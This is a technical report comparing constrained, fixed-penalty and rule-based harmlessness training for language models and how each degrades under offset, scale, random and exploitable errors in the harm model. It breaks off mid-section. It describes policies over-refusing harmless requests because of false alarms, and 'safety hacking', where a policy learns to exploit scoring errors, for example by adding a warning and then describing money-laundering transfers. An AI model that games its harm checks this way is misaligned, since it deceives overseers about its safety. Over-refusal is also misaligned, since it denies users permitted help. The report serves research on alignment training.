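# How constrained, fixed-penalty and rule-based harmlessness training cope with errors in the harm model

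## The three training schemes and the ways a harm model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations. They then sample several responses to the same prompt, have people pick the one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a single score that predicts those choices. Finally, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

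A helpfulness score doesn't stop the policy from giving useful responses to dangerous requests, so developers add a second score for harm. This score also comes from a model, which can be a cost model fitted to human judgments, a safety classifier, or a language model that checks responses against written rules. This report calls any of these a harm model. All harm models make mistakes, and the damage from a given mistake depends partly on how training uses the harm score. Developers can set a limit on average harm and let the weight on harm adjust automatically, subtract a fixed penalty, or add up the results of many small rule checks.

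### Reward, drift and the conflict with harmlessness

The reward model rests on a statistical formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $R(x,y)$ for its reward. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 2 in reward corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, and a reward has no natural zero. This hardly matters for helpfulness, because training depends only on which response is better, but it matters a good deal for harm, as explained below.

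The reward model was trained on responses from the starting model, or something close to it, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that model. Developers therefore subtract a drift penalty from the score. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to each token, using the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, with $\beta = 0.1$.

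The slides for the conference talk *Safe RLHF* (2024) also give an example in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Response A declines and says that the assistant gives no advice on illegal activities. Response B says that careful planning and patience are needed, then begins to give the steps. An annotator judging only helpfulness should prefer B, which is more complete and better organized, while one judging only harmlessness should prefer A. If annotators have to give a single overall verdict, they weigh the two qualities without recording how, and the reward model learns the resulting mixture.

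Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate rankings for helpfulness and safety and fitted a model to each. Separating the rankings made annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. Training still needs a way to combine the two scores, because a policy that refuses everything is harmless but useless.

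### One notation for the three objectives

Let $C(x,y)$ be the estimated harm of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where higher means more harmful, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be the average over prompts and the responses that the policy $\pi$ generates. The formulas leave out the drift penalty.

Constrained training maximizes average reward while keeping average estimated harm at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(x,y)]\le d.$$

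Safe RLHF uses this scheme. (Dai and colleagues, who invented it, write the limit as $-d$; here $d$ is the limit itself.) They first wanted a stronger constraint, a cost of zero or less for every response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that they limited the average instead because neural networks can hardly solve a problem that bounds the cost of every possible response. But an average can hide harmful responses. Five responses at a cost of $-3$ and one at $+9$ average $-1$, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in six is badly harmful. A limit below zero gives some margin, and Dai and colleagues used limits of 0, $-3$ and $-3$ in their three rounds of training.

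To solve the constrained problem they turn it into a game between the policy and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(x,y)]-d\big).$$

While the average cost exceeds the limit, the minimization raises $\lambda$, which gives harm more weight. Once the average falls below the limit, $\lambda$ decreases and helpfulness regains weight.

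A fixed penalty dispenses with both the limit and the adjustment:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(x,y)-\nu\, C(x,y)\big],$$

with one constant $\nu$ throughout training. Dai and colleagues call this reward shaping and use it as their comparison. Hold $\lambda$ still in the constrained objective and the two formulas differ only by the constant $\lambda d$, which has no effect on which policy is best. Whatever separates constrained training from a fixed penalty must therefore lie in how $\lambda$ moves.

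*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) combines the limit with a fixed weight. It subtracts a rectified penalty, $\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d,\,0)$ with $\lambda$ constant, which applies only when average harm exceeds the limit $d$. A plain fixed penalty keeps rewarding the policy for reducing harm even below that limit.

The rule-based scheme, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed at OpenAI, replaces the single harm score with a sum:

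$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big].$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are a grader model's estimates of the probability that a narrow statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology or expresses inability to comply. The developers fit the weights $w_i$ before reinforcement learning starts and don't change them afterwards. In that respect, the scheme resembles a fixed penalty with many small terms.

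Rule-based training penalizes over-refusal directly. Its rules depend on how the policy should treat the prompt, and when the policy should comply, they rank a refusal lowest, which reduces the rule-based part of the reward. A cost model trained on harmlessness judgments has no such penalty, because annotators don't count refusing a harmless request as harmful. Under a constraint or a fixed penalty, over-refusal is therefore discouraged only by the helpfulness reward that the policy loses.

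### How Safe RLHF's cost model gets its zero

A limit on average cost makes sense only if the cost scores have an absolute meaning, and the pairwise formula makes them meaningful only relative to each other. *Safe RLHF* makes this point to explain why an ordinary pairwise model is inadequate for harmlessness, where someone has to define the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The missing information comes from the labels. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister project, used a two-stage annotation procedure that Safe RLHF adopted. Annotators first checked each prompt and response against 14 categories of harm, including violence, financial crime and self-harm, and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness, and any response marked safe had to rank above any that was not.

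Each training example thus has a more harmful response $y_w$, a less harmful response $y_l$, and a label $s$ for each, $+1$ if harmful and $-1$ if harmless. (The $w$ stands for "win", which takes some getting used to, since here the winner is the worse response.) The cost model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

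The term on the left is the usual pairwise term, which falls as the more harmful response scores further above the less harmful one. Adding a constant to both scores leaves this term unchanged but changes the two classification terms on the right. For a response that scores 2, the classification term is about 0.13 if the label is "harmful" and about 2.13 if it is "harmless". Training lowers the loss by moving the scores of responses labeled harmful above zero and the scores of those labeled harmless below it.

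Zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe because Dai and colleagues assign a cost of 0 to an imaginary response $y_0$ that sits exactly between the two. The Bradley–Terry probability that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is then $\sigma(C(x,y)-0)=\sigma(C(x,y))$. A "harmful" label counts as a comparison in which $y$ was more harmful than $y_0$, and a "harmless" label counts as one in which $y$ was less harmful. The whole loss therefore consists of pairwise comparisons, many of them against $y_0$.

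The classification terms also give meaning to the spacing of the scores. Alone, they amount to logistic regression, under which a cost of 2 means an 88% probability that annotators would call the response harmful. The pairwise term makes the costs deviate somewhat from this interpretation. So does a small penalty on the square of each cost, added in the second and third rounds with a coefficient of 0.01, because it pulls all scores towards zero.

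Pandit and colleagues object that the pairwise term can overwhelm the labels. With $K$ responses there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but, by their count, only $K$ labels. In their toy case, one very safe response has a cost of $-0.9$, and annotators always judge a second safe response more harmful. With five responses, the comparisons outnumber the labels two to one, and the best-fitting cost for the second response is about $+0.1$, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

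The count is wrong for Safe RLHF's loss as printed above. Each pair brings its own classification terms for both members, so a response that appears in ten comparisons also gets ten label terms. The ratio stays at one to one however many responses there are. With that ratio, the second response in the toy calculation settles at $-0.45$, half the cost of the first and below the boundary. More generally, at a cost of zero the label term pushes a safe response down with force ½, while a comparison with another safe response at cost $C_1$ pushes it up with force $\sigma(C_1)$, which is less than ½ whenever $C_1$ is negative. The loss itself therefore has no tendency to push safe responses over the boundary, though a real cost model may still get its zero wrong, since a neural network cannot set each score independently and the labels may be bad.

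### How the multiplier moves

After each step of training, Safe RLHF compares a moving average of recent costs, $\bar C_k$, with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar C_k-d\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the later two, and $\lambda$ started at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. Because $\lambda_k$ also appears on the right-hand side of the rule, the multiplier adjusts faster when it is larger, so it speeds up as it rises and slows down as it falls. If $\alpha=0.04$, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and average cost stays exactly 1 above the limit, the rule implies that $\lambda$ doubles after 13 updates and passes 10 after 24. If average cost instead stays 1 below the limit, $\lambda$ takes about 25 updates to halve and about 100 to fall to a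 fifth. In a real run the excess shrinks as the policy responds, so these figures illustrate the rule, not an actual training curve. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which implements the same constrained objective, keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum.

The multiplier does not simply enlarge the harm term. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so that reward and cost enter the policy update with weights

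$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, helpfulness and harm each get half the weight. At $\lambda=9$, helpfulness gets a tenth and harm nine tenths, and at $\lambda=99$ helpfulness gets only a hundredth. Because the weights always sum to one, a growing multiplier reduces the weight on helpfulness without making the updates bigger.

The textbook form of the constrained objective, given in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), subtracts the whole drift penalty from the reward, so dividing by $1+\lambda$ would shrink both. Dai and colleagues instead subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. When the two halves are recombined, the factor $1+\lambda$ cancels, and the penalty keeps a constant weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with their settings, whatever the multiplier's value.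 At $\lambda = 9$, that is half the weight on helpfulness. A separate loss that keeps the policy fluent on ordinary example conversations is not rescaled.

Constrained training therefore uses the cost model in two ways. It uses the model to compare responses, as fixed-penalty training also does, so that the policy learns which to make more likely. It also uses the model to measure average harm against the limit, which determines how much weight the comparisons get. An error in the cost model can distort either use without affecting the other.

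### Five kinds of error

Let $C^*(x,y)$ be the cost that a faultless harm model would assign. A useful way to write what the real one assigns is

$$C(x,y)=a\,C^*(x,y)+b+e(x,y).$$

An **offset error** is a nonzero $b$, which makes every score too high or too low by the same amount. With $b=1.5$, a harmless response that should score $-1$ scores $+0.5$ and is treated as harmful. Annotation instructions that are stricter than the developers intended could produce an error like this.

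A possible real case comes from Pandit and colleagues, who ran a policy trained with Safe RLHF on 1,000 prompts. Human experts confirmed at least 714 of its responses as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe, so it scored at least 620 harmless responses as harmful. It was right about 86 of the 94 it marked as safe. A boundary in the wrong place would produce this pattern, but so would high scores for certain words, and these counts are not enough to distinguish the two. The evidence also comes from researchers who recommend a rival cost model.

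A **scale error** is an $a$ other than 1. The scores keep their order and their signs, but all of them are too far from zero or too close to it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open safety classifiers on twelve datasets and found them overconfident. Several of the models they plotted made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Multiplying the scores can produce this overconfidence. For example, a score of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% probability of harm, and tripling the score raises the probability to 99%. Among other remedies, Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides all the scores behind the probabilities by one constant. It worked well for classifying responses, so at least part of the miscalibration there was a scale error.

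The remaining kinds live in $e(x,y)$, the part of the error that varies from response to response.

**Random misses and false alarms** follow no pattern. A miss is a harmful response that the harm model scores as harmless, and a false alarm is the reverse. Human labels are the obvious source of these errors. Ji and colleagues report that in the larger of the two *BeaverTails* datasets, annotators agreed with each other on the safe/unsafe label 81.68% of the time and on the harmlessness ranking 60.91% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. If every case had a right answer and annotators erred independently and equally often in both directions, one annotator would get about 10% of labels and 27% of rankings wrong. The noise that reaches a cost model should be smaller, because some of the disagreement must be difference of opinion and each response in that dataset received more than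 three annotations on average.

**Concentrated false alarms** cluster on certain topics or words, so they all push in the same direction on the same subject, whereas random ones scatter over everything the policy writes and partly cancel in an average. Pandit and colleagues give the case of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says that this needs a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which is unsafe. The model even gave an unsafe score, 0.70, to a response that refused to help a user get sensitive information from government databases because social engineering is dangerous and unethical. The cost model probably reacts to words such as "dangerous" regardless of context. The critics chose these examples, so they show that the error exists but give little evidence of how often it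 occurs.

**Exploitable errors** are mistakes in the harm model that training rewards the policy for finding. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for the selection of a response that satisfies the learned safety constraint but violates the true one. The paper studies a method that involves no training, which draws many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward among those that pass a safety filter, but reinforcement learning selects in a similar way. If a harm model gave credit for warnings, for example, a policy could learn to say that money laundering is illegal and then describe the transfers. Pandit and colleagues print a response like this from a policy trained with Safe RLHF, though the response alone doesn't establish that the policy learned to write it because of a scoring error.

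Developers can estimate an offset or a rate of random misses on a fixed set of responses, but a test before training may not find exploitable errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, explains why this is a problem for learned rewards, and the same reasoning applies to learned costs. The learned score is a surrogate that may fit the preference data well, but training then optimizes that score and so changes which responses the policy produces. An error on one response in ten thousand is invisible in the test set, yet it dominates the outcome if the policy shifts toward responses with that error.

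All five kinds of error can also affect a rule-based reward, but they do so one proposition at a time. For example, a grader that says yes too readily when asked whether a response refuses has an offset error on that feature, while its grades on other features may be accurate.

### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Developers often measure a harm model's quality by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as human annotators did. Offset and scale errors don't affect ranking accuracy, because adding 10 to every score or tripling every score leaves the order of each pair unchanged.

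Classification accuracy, the share of responses on the correct side of zero, registers an offset error but still misses a scale error, since multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Calibration is the stricter property. A calibrated model that assigns 80% probability to its verdicts turns out to be right in 80% of those cases. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Liu and colleagues define by sorting $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence:

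$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If the predictions in a bin have an average confidence of 95% but only 70% of them are right, the bin has a gap of 25 points, which is weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Offset and scale errors both cause such gaps.

A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard, one of the classifiers in the study, had the highest F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of those tested, at 92.8%. Its calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%, and anything above 10% is usually considered poor. This might be acceptable for a safety filter that only makes yes-or-no decisions, but a training scheme that multiplies the score by a weight, or compares its average with a limit, uses the score's actual value.

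The accuracies that Dai and colleagues report for their own cost models show how loosely the measures hang together:

| Training round | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

Between the first and second rounds, ranking improved slightly while classification fell by 11 points. The second test was presumably harder, because the team had begun to add prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, but this did not lower the ranking figure. Neither column measures calibration.

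### What it means to degrade least

A scheme degrades little if a given error in the harm model changes the trained policy little. Two changes matter. Write $H$ for the share of responses that really are harmful and $O$ for the over-refusal rate, the share of prompts deserving a response that the policy declines. Train the same scheme once with a sound harm model and once with a faulty one. The result is a pair of numbers:

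$$\Delta H=H_{\text{faulty}}-H_{\text{sound}},\qquad \Delta O=O_{\text{faulty}}-O_{\text{sound}}.$$

Either can be negative. A harm model with many false alarms may well lower $H$ and raise $O$, so a reader who looks only at harm would mistake the error for an improvement.

Mu and colleagues measure both quantities as success rates. Their "Not-Unsafe" is the percentage of responses without disallowed content, and their "Not-Overrefuse" is the percentage of prompts deserving compliance that the policy doesn't refuse. They then combine the two into one F1 score, which is convenient for ranking policies but unhelpful here. A policy that scores 98% on Not-Unsafe and 90% on Not-Overrefuse gets the same F1 of 93.8 as a policy with those scores reversed, although the first over-refuses more and the second produces more disallowed content. When the two rates are kept separate, sometimes no scheme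 is better on both. If an error adds 4 points of harm under one scheme and 12 points of over-refusal under another, the choice between them depends on what the policy is for.

Both numbers must be measured by a judge other than the harm model used in training, because that model would repeat its mistakes when grading the result. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their automatic evaluation, which reuses the graded propositions, and they add human raters and outside benchmarks as a check. One of those benchmarks, XSTest, tests specifically for over-refusal by including harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Dai and colleagues have people label responses as harmful or not, which gives $H$, but they measure helpfulness by having judges compare pairs of responses. Over-refusal is only one of several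 things that can make a response unhelpful in these comparisons, so $O$ can't be calculated from them.

### When the harm model is weaker than the policy

A harm model counts as weaker than the policy when it is built from a smaller language model, or more precisely from one trained with less computing power. Such a model might fail to understand what a more capable policy writes. Size is only a rough guide, because a harm model also depends on its training data. The cost model of Pandit and colleagues, for instance, starts from a model with 7 billion parameters but was trained on only 2,500 labelled examples. Weakness is also distinct from miscalibration. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while the WildGuard figures above show a strong model that is miscalibrated.

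Most published training runs do not test this case. Safe RLHF starts its reward model, cost model and policy from versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* tests the reverse, with a 7-billion-parameter cost model and a 70-million-parameter policy.

Mu and colleagues test some harm models that are weaker than the policy. They use four sizes of model. The largest, called Large, is comparable to GPT-4, and the other three used roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its computing power. In their main results the grader, which serves as the harm model, is Large, so it is at least as strong as the policy. In one set of runs, though, they keep the policy at the 0.5% size and vary the grader. The two smallest graders have about a fifth and a five-hundredth of the policy's computing power. The smallest grader correctly answered 43.8% of the yes-or-no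 questions that make up the reward, and the largest answered 93.6% correctly.

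## What calculation predicts for each kind of error

We can calculate some effects of errors in the harm model without training a policy, because each scheme is an optimization problem. We add an error to the harm score, solve the problem again and see how the optimal policy changes. Actual training may not reach that policy.

The running example was invented for this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. An assistant receives requests, 90% of them harmless and 10% harmful, and either answers or refuses each one. An answer earns a helpfulness reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0. Only answering a harmful request does harm. The harm model gives each flagged response a score of 1 and every other response 0, and it never flags a refusal. Constrained training limits the average score to 0.02, so at most 2% of all responses can be flagged. Fixed-penalty training subtracts 5 from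 the reward for each flagged response.

The policy answers a share $p$ of harmless requests and a share $q$ of harmful ones. Its average reward is $0.9p+0.1q$, and the share of its responses that are actually harmful is $H=0.1q$. If the harm model makes no mistakes, the constraint is $0.1q\le 0.02$, so the best policy answers every harmless request and 20% of the harmful ones. Under the fixed penalty, answering a harmful request gives a net reward of $1-5=-4$ and refusing gives 0, so the policy refuses all harmful requests.

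The two schemes therefore have different starting points, because a policy that gains from answering will use all the harm that a limit allows. At the optimum the multiplier is 1, so answering a harmful request is worth $1-1=0$, the same as refusing, and the policy can answer some and refuse others. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same structure for constrained problems in general. When the constraint binds, the best policy mixes two behaviors in the proportion that meets the constraint exactly, and errors in the estimated costs change that proportion. With a fixed penalty, an error changes nothing until it is large enough to reverse the comparison between answering and refusing, and then the policy switches its response to every request of that type at once.

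### Offset and scale errors

An offset error of $b$ on every response turns the fixed-penalty objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R-\nu(C^*+b)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R-\nu C^*\big]-\nu b.$$

With a fixed penalty, a constant offset $b$ in the harm score adds $\nu b$ to the penalty for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. With a constraint, the offset changes the limit on true harm, which becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C^*]\le d-b$. In the example, an offset of $+0.01$ cuts the share of harmful requests answered from 20% to 10%, and an offset of $-0.03$ raises it to 50%. On Safe RLHF's scale, a limit of $-3$ and an offset of $+1.5$ amount to a true limit of $-4.5$. A constrained policy therefore moves towards refusal when the harm model scores too high and towards harm when it scores too low.

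A fixed penalty would give the same policy even if the offset varied between prompts, because the policy chooses only the responses. For example, the policy would not change if the harm model scored everything written about poisons 2 points too high, refusals included. Under a constraint, those 2 points would count towards the average. If a tenth of the prompts were about poisons, the limit would in effect tighten by 0.2, and the policy would have to lower its average score by that amount wherever it could do so with the least loss of reward, perhaps on a different subject.

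Research on control tasks supports the direction of this prediction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason why constrained learners violate their limits during training. The error there is in the learner's own estimate of future cost rather than in a harm model's score, but an estimate that is too low loosens the limit in either case. The paper proposes adding extra cost near states the learner has recorded as unsafe, which amounts to a positive offset where an underestimate would be most dangerous.

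A scale error of $a$ changes the fixed penalty's effective weight to $a\nu$. In the example, doubling or halving the scores changes nothing, because answering a harmful request stays unattractive as long as the effective weight is above 1. But real responses vary continuously in helpfulness and harm, so some will be close enough to the margin for any change of weight to matter.

The constraint becomes $a\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C^*]\le d$, or

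$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C^*]\le \frac{d}{a}.$$

If the limit is zero, the scale of the scores doesn't affect the result. Multiplying scores can't move an average across zero, and the multiplier compensates by settling at a proportionally smaller value. But Dai and colleagues used a limit of zero only in their first round. With their later limit of $-3$, an overconfident cost model that triples every score loosens the constraint, because a true average of $-1$ is enough to meet it. A cost model that halves every score tightens the constraint, requiring a true average of $-6$. With a positive limit, these effects reverse. Doubling the scores in the example halves the allowance, so the policy answers 10% of harmful requests instead of 20%.

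Even with a limit of zero, the scale of the harm scores has some effect on Safe RLHF, because the drift penalty keeps a constant weight while the weights on helpfulness and harm depend on the multiplier. If the multiplier would settle at 1 with error-free scores, helpfulness and harm would each get a weight of 0.5. If the harm scores triple and the multiplier falls to a third, helpfulness gets a weight of 0.75 and harm gets 0.25, which on tripled scores is equivalent to 0.75. The balance between helpfulness and harm is unchanged, but both have grown by half relative to the drift penalty, so the policy can move further from its starting point.

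Developers can also remove offset and scale errors from a fixed penalty by standardizing the harm scores on their own, before weighing them against helpfulness. In group relative policy optimization, a common training algorithm, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's standardized score is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that adding a constant to the raw scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the standardized scores essentially unchanged. Standardizing the combined reward removes only the offset, because the scale error has already changed the balance between harm and helpfulness.

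### Random misses and false alarms

Let $f$ be the probability of a false alarm on a harmless response and $m$ the probability of a miss on a harmful one. Assume for now that neither rate depends on what the policy writes, and that the harm model can flag refusals like any other response. If a share $H$ of responses is harmful, the harm model flags a share

$$\hat H=(1-m)H+f(1-H)=f+(1-f-m)H.$$

Random errors thus act like an offset of $f$ and a scale of $1-f-m$ at the same time. Cai and colleagues prove this relation for automatic checkers of mathematical answers, which sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject right ones. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, had earlier modeled noisy rewards in the same way, with a table of probabilities for mistaking each level of reward for another. Both papers concern a single reward that the learner maximizes.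 Putting the relation into the constraint and the fixed penalty gives an effective limit on true harm and an effective penalty:

$$H\le\frac{d-f}{1-f-m},\qquad \nu_{\text{eff}}=\nu\,(1-f-m).$$

Misses loosen the constraint, and false alarms tighten it unless misses are so frequent that the constraint no longer binds. Both kinds of error weaken a fixed penalty. False alarms affect refusals and harmless answers equally, so they give the policy no reason to refuse, and they narrow the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless responses. If errors were uniform, they could push a policy trained with a fixed penalty only towards harm.

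Cai and colleagues remark that the factor $1-f-m$ can be absorbed into the learning rate, the size of the training steps. This is correct for a single reward, where a smaller factor means slower progress in the same direction. In harmlessness training, however, the factor multiplies harm but not helpfulness, so a larger learning rate would speed up learning on both without restoring the balance between them.

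A developer who knows the false-alarm rate $f$ and the miss rate $m$ can hold true harm at a limit $D$ by setting the limit on estimated harm to $f+(1-f-m)D$. With 5% false alarms and 30% misses, a true limit of 2% requires a limit of 6.3% on flagged responses. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) makes a similar adjustment for classifiers that must treat two groups alike when the records of group membership contain errors. Its algorithm multiplies the permitted unfairness by one minus the sum of the two noise rates. It adds no constant, presumably because comparing the groups cancels anything that affects both equally.

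The alternative is to correct each score. Both noisy-reward papers derive a version of this correction, which for scores of 0 and 1 means subtracting $f$ and dividing by $1-f-m$. The corrected score is right on average but more variable. Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples their learning algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to $1/(1-f-m)^2$. This factor is 2.4 at 5% false alarms and 30% misses, and 100 at 5% and 85%. It goes to infinity as the two rates approach a sum of 1, where a flag no longer carries any information. The correction also needs good estimates of the rates. When Cai and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong estimates, it held up well if they underestimated the total noise but deteriorated if they overestimated it, because an overestimate makes the divisor too small.

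### The example with false alarms and misses

In the example the harm model never flags a refusal, which changes the role of false alarms. They are now a cost of answering, and the policy can avoid them by refusing. The share of flagged responses is

$$\hat H=0.9\,p f+0.1\,q\,(1-m).$$

With 5% false alarms and 30% misses, the constraint is $0.045p+0.07q\le0.02$. Harmless answers earn 20 units of reward per unit of estimated harm, compared with 1.4 for harmful ones, so the policy uses the whole allowance on harmless answers. This lets it answer only $0.02/0.045$, or 44%, of harmless requests, and it refuses the other 56% along with every harmful request. Under the fixed penalty of 5, a harmless answer earns 1 and incurs an average penalty of $5\times0.05=0.25$, so the policy still answers all harmless requests. A harmful answer has an average net reward of $1-5\times0.7=-2.5$, so the policy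 refuses it.

Misses without false alarms work the other way. If the harm model misses 70% of harmful answers, the constraint is $0.03q\le0.02$ and the policy answers 67% of harmful requests. Under the penalty, a harmful answer is still worth $1-1.5=-0.5$, so the policy answers none. At 85% misses, answering everything yields flags on only 1.5% of responses, which is within the constraint's 2% limit. The penalty also fails, because a harmful answer is now worth $1-0.75=0.25$.

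So far the fixed penalty looks more robust, but that depends on its weight. With a penalty of 25, the same 5% false-alarm rate makes a harmless answer worth $1-1.25=-0.25$, so the policy refuses every request. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmless requests answered, then the share of harmful ones.

| Errors of the harm model | Constraint, limit 0.02 | Fixed penalty of 5 | Fixed penalty of 25 |
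|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 20% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 5% false alarms, 30% misses | 44%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 70% misses | 100%, 67% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 85% misses | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% |

With a fixed penalty $\nu$, the policy refuses all harmless requests once the false-alarm rate $f$ exceeds $1/\nu$, and answers all harmful ones once $1-m$ falls below $1/\nu$, where $m$ is the miss rate. A larger penalty therefore makes the scheme more robust to misses but less robust to false alarms. Raising it from 5 to 25 increases the tolerable miss rate from 80% to 96%, but lowers the tolerable false-alarm rate from 20% to 4%.

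The constraint starts to block harmless answers at a false-alarm rate of only 2.2%, because false alarms alone then use up the allowance. It blocks them gradually, however, because its multiplier adjusts. With 5% false alarms and 30% misses, the multiplier rises from 1 to 20, the value at which a harmless answer is worth exactly nothing. A fixed penalty below 20 lets all the harmless answers through and one above 20 blocks them all, but the multiplier settles at 20, so the constraint blocks only some of them. When the harm model misses 70% of harmful answers, the multiplier settles at 3.3, below the fixed penalty of 5, so the constraint lets more harm through than the fixed penalty does.

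If a developer set the limit to zero to prevent harmful answers, any false-alarm rate above zero would force the policy in this example to refuse every harmless request. If the developer knows the error rates and raises the limit to 0.059 instead, the policy again answers all harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones, as it did with a faultless harm model.

### When no policy can meet the limit

In the worked example, a policy can always satisfy the constraint by refusing everything, because refusals are never flagged. If the harm model flags some refusals too, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose it flags 5% of all harmless responses, including refusals. No policy can then bring the share of flagged responses below 5%, which is above the 2% limit. The formula gives an effective limit of $(0.02-0.05)/0.65$, which is negative, and no policy can produce a negative amount of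 harm.

An offset can have the same effect. Suppose the safest policy training could find would score $-4$ with an accurate cost model, but the actual model adds 1.5 to every score. The lowest average cost training can reach is then $-2.5$, half a point above Safe RLHF's limit of $-3$. With a learning rate of 0.04 and a starting value of 1, Safe RLHF's update rule responds to that constant excess by raising the multiplier past 10 after 47 updates and past 100 after 52, when helpfulness has less than a hundredth of the weight. The rule keeps raising the multiplier because the policy can't remove the excess.

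Such a policy's behavior depends on small differences between flag rates. If the harm model flags harmless answers and refusals at exactly the same rate, refusing a harmless request doesn't reduce estimated harm. Even a tiny weight on helpfulness then makes the policy answer it, while the enormous multiplier makes the policy refuse every harmful request, which is the ideal behavior. But if the harm model flags 5% of harmless answers and 4% of refusals, each refusal reduces estimated harm by 0.01, and once the multiplier passes 100 the policy refuses everything. Under a fixed penalty of 5, the same difference lowers the reward for answering by only 0.05 relative to refusing, and the policy keeps answering.

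False alarms therefore cause over-refusal to the extent that they affect answers more often than refusals. Pandit and colleagues report results on XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark that also includes harmful prompts. On responses from a Safe RLHF policy, people counted 221 correct answers to harmless prompts and 179 correct refusals of harmful ones, while Safe RLHF's cost model counted 18 and 14. If the model's counts are of responses it scored as safe, it accepted about 8% of each kind, so its errors were nearly uniform. On responses from the rival policy, people counted 225 answers and 191 refusals, while the cost model counted 86 and 51. On that reading, it was harsher on refusals than on answers, the reverse of the worked example. These numbers come from critics of the cost model and cover one benchmark, but they are a reason not to assume that the cost model will score refusals as safe.

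They also suggest that a limit can be unreachable in practice. Safe RLHF's cost model scored nine in ten of the same critics' 1,000 responses as unsafe, so the average on such prompts was probably nowhere near $-3$, and a training run on them would have kept raising the multiplier.

### Why the rectified penalty caps the pressure

The rectified penalty, with $\Lambda$ for its fixed weight, has a second form:

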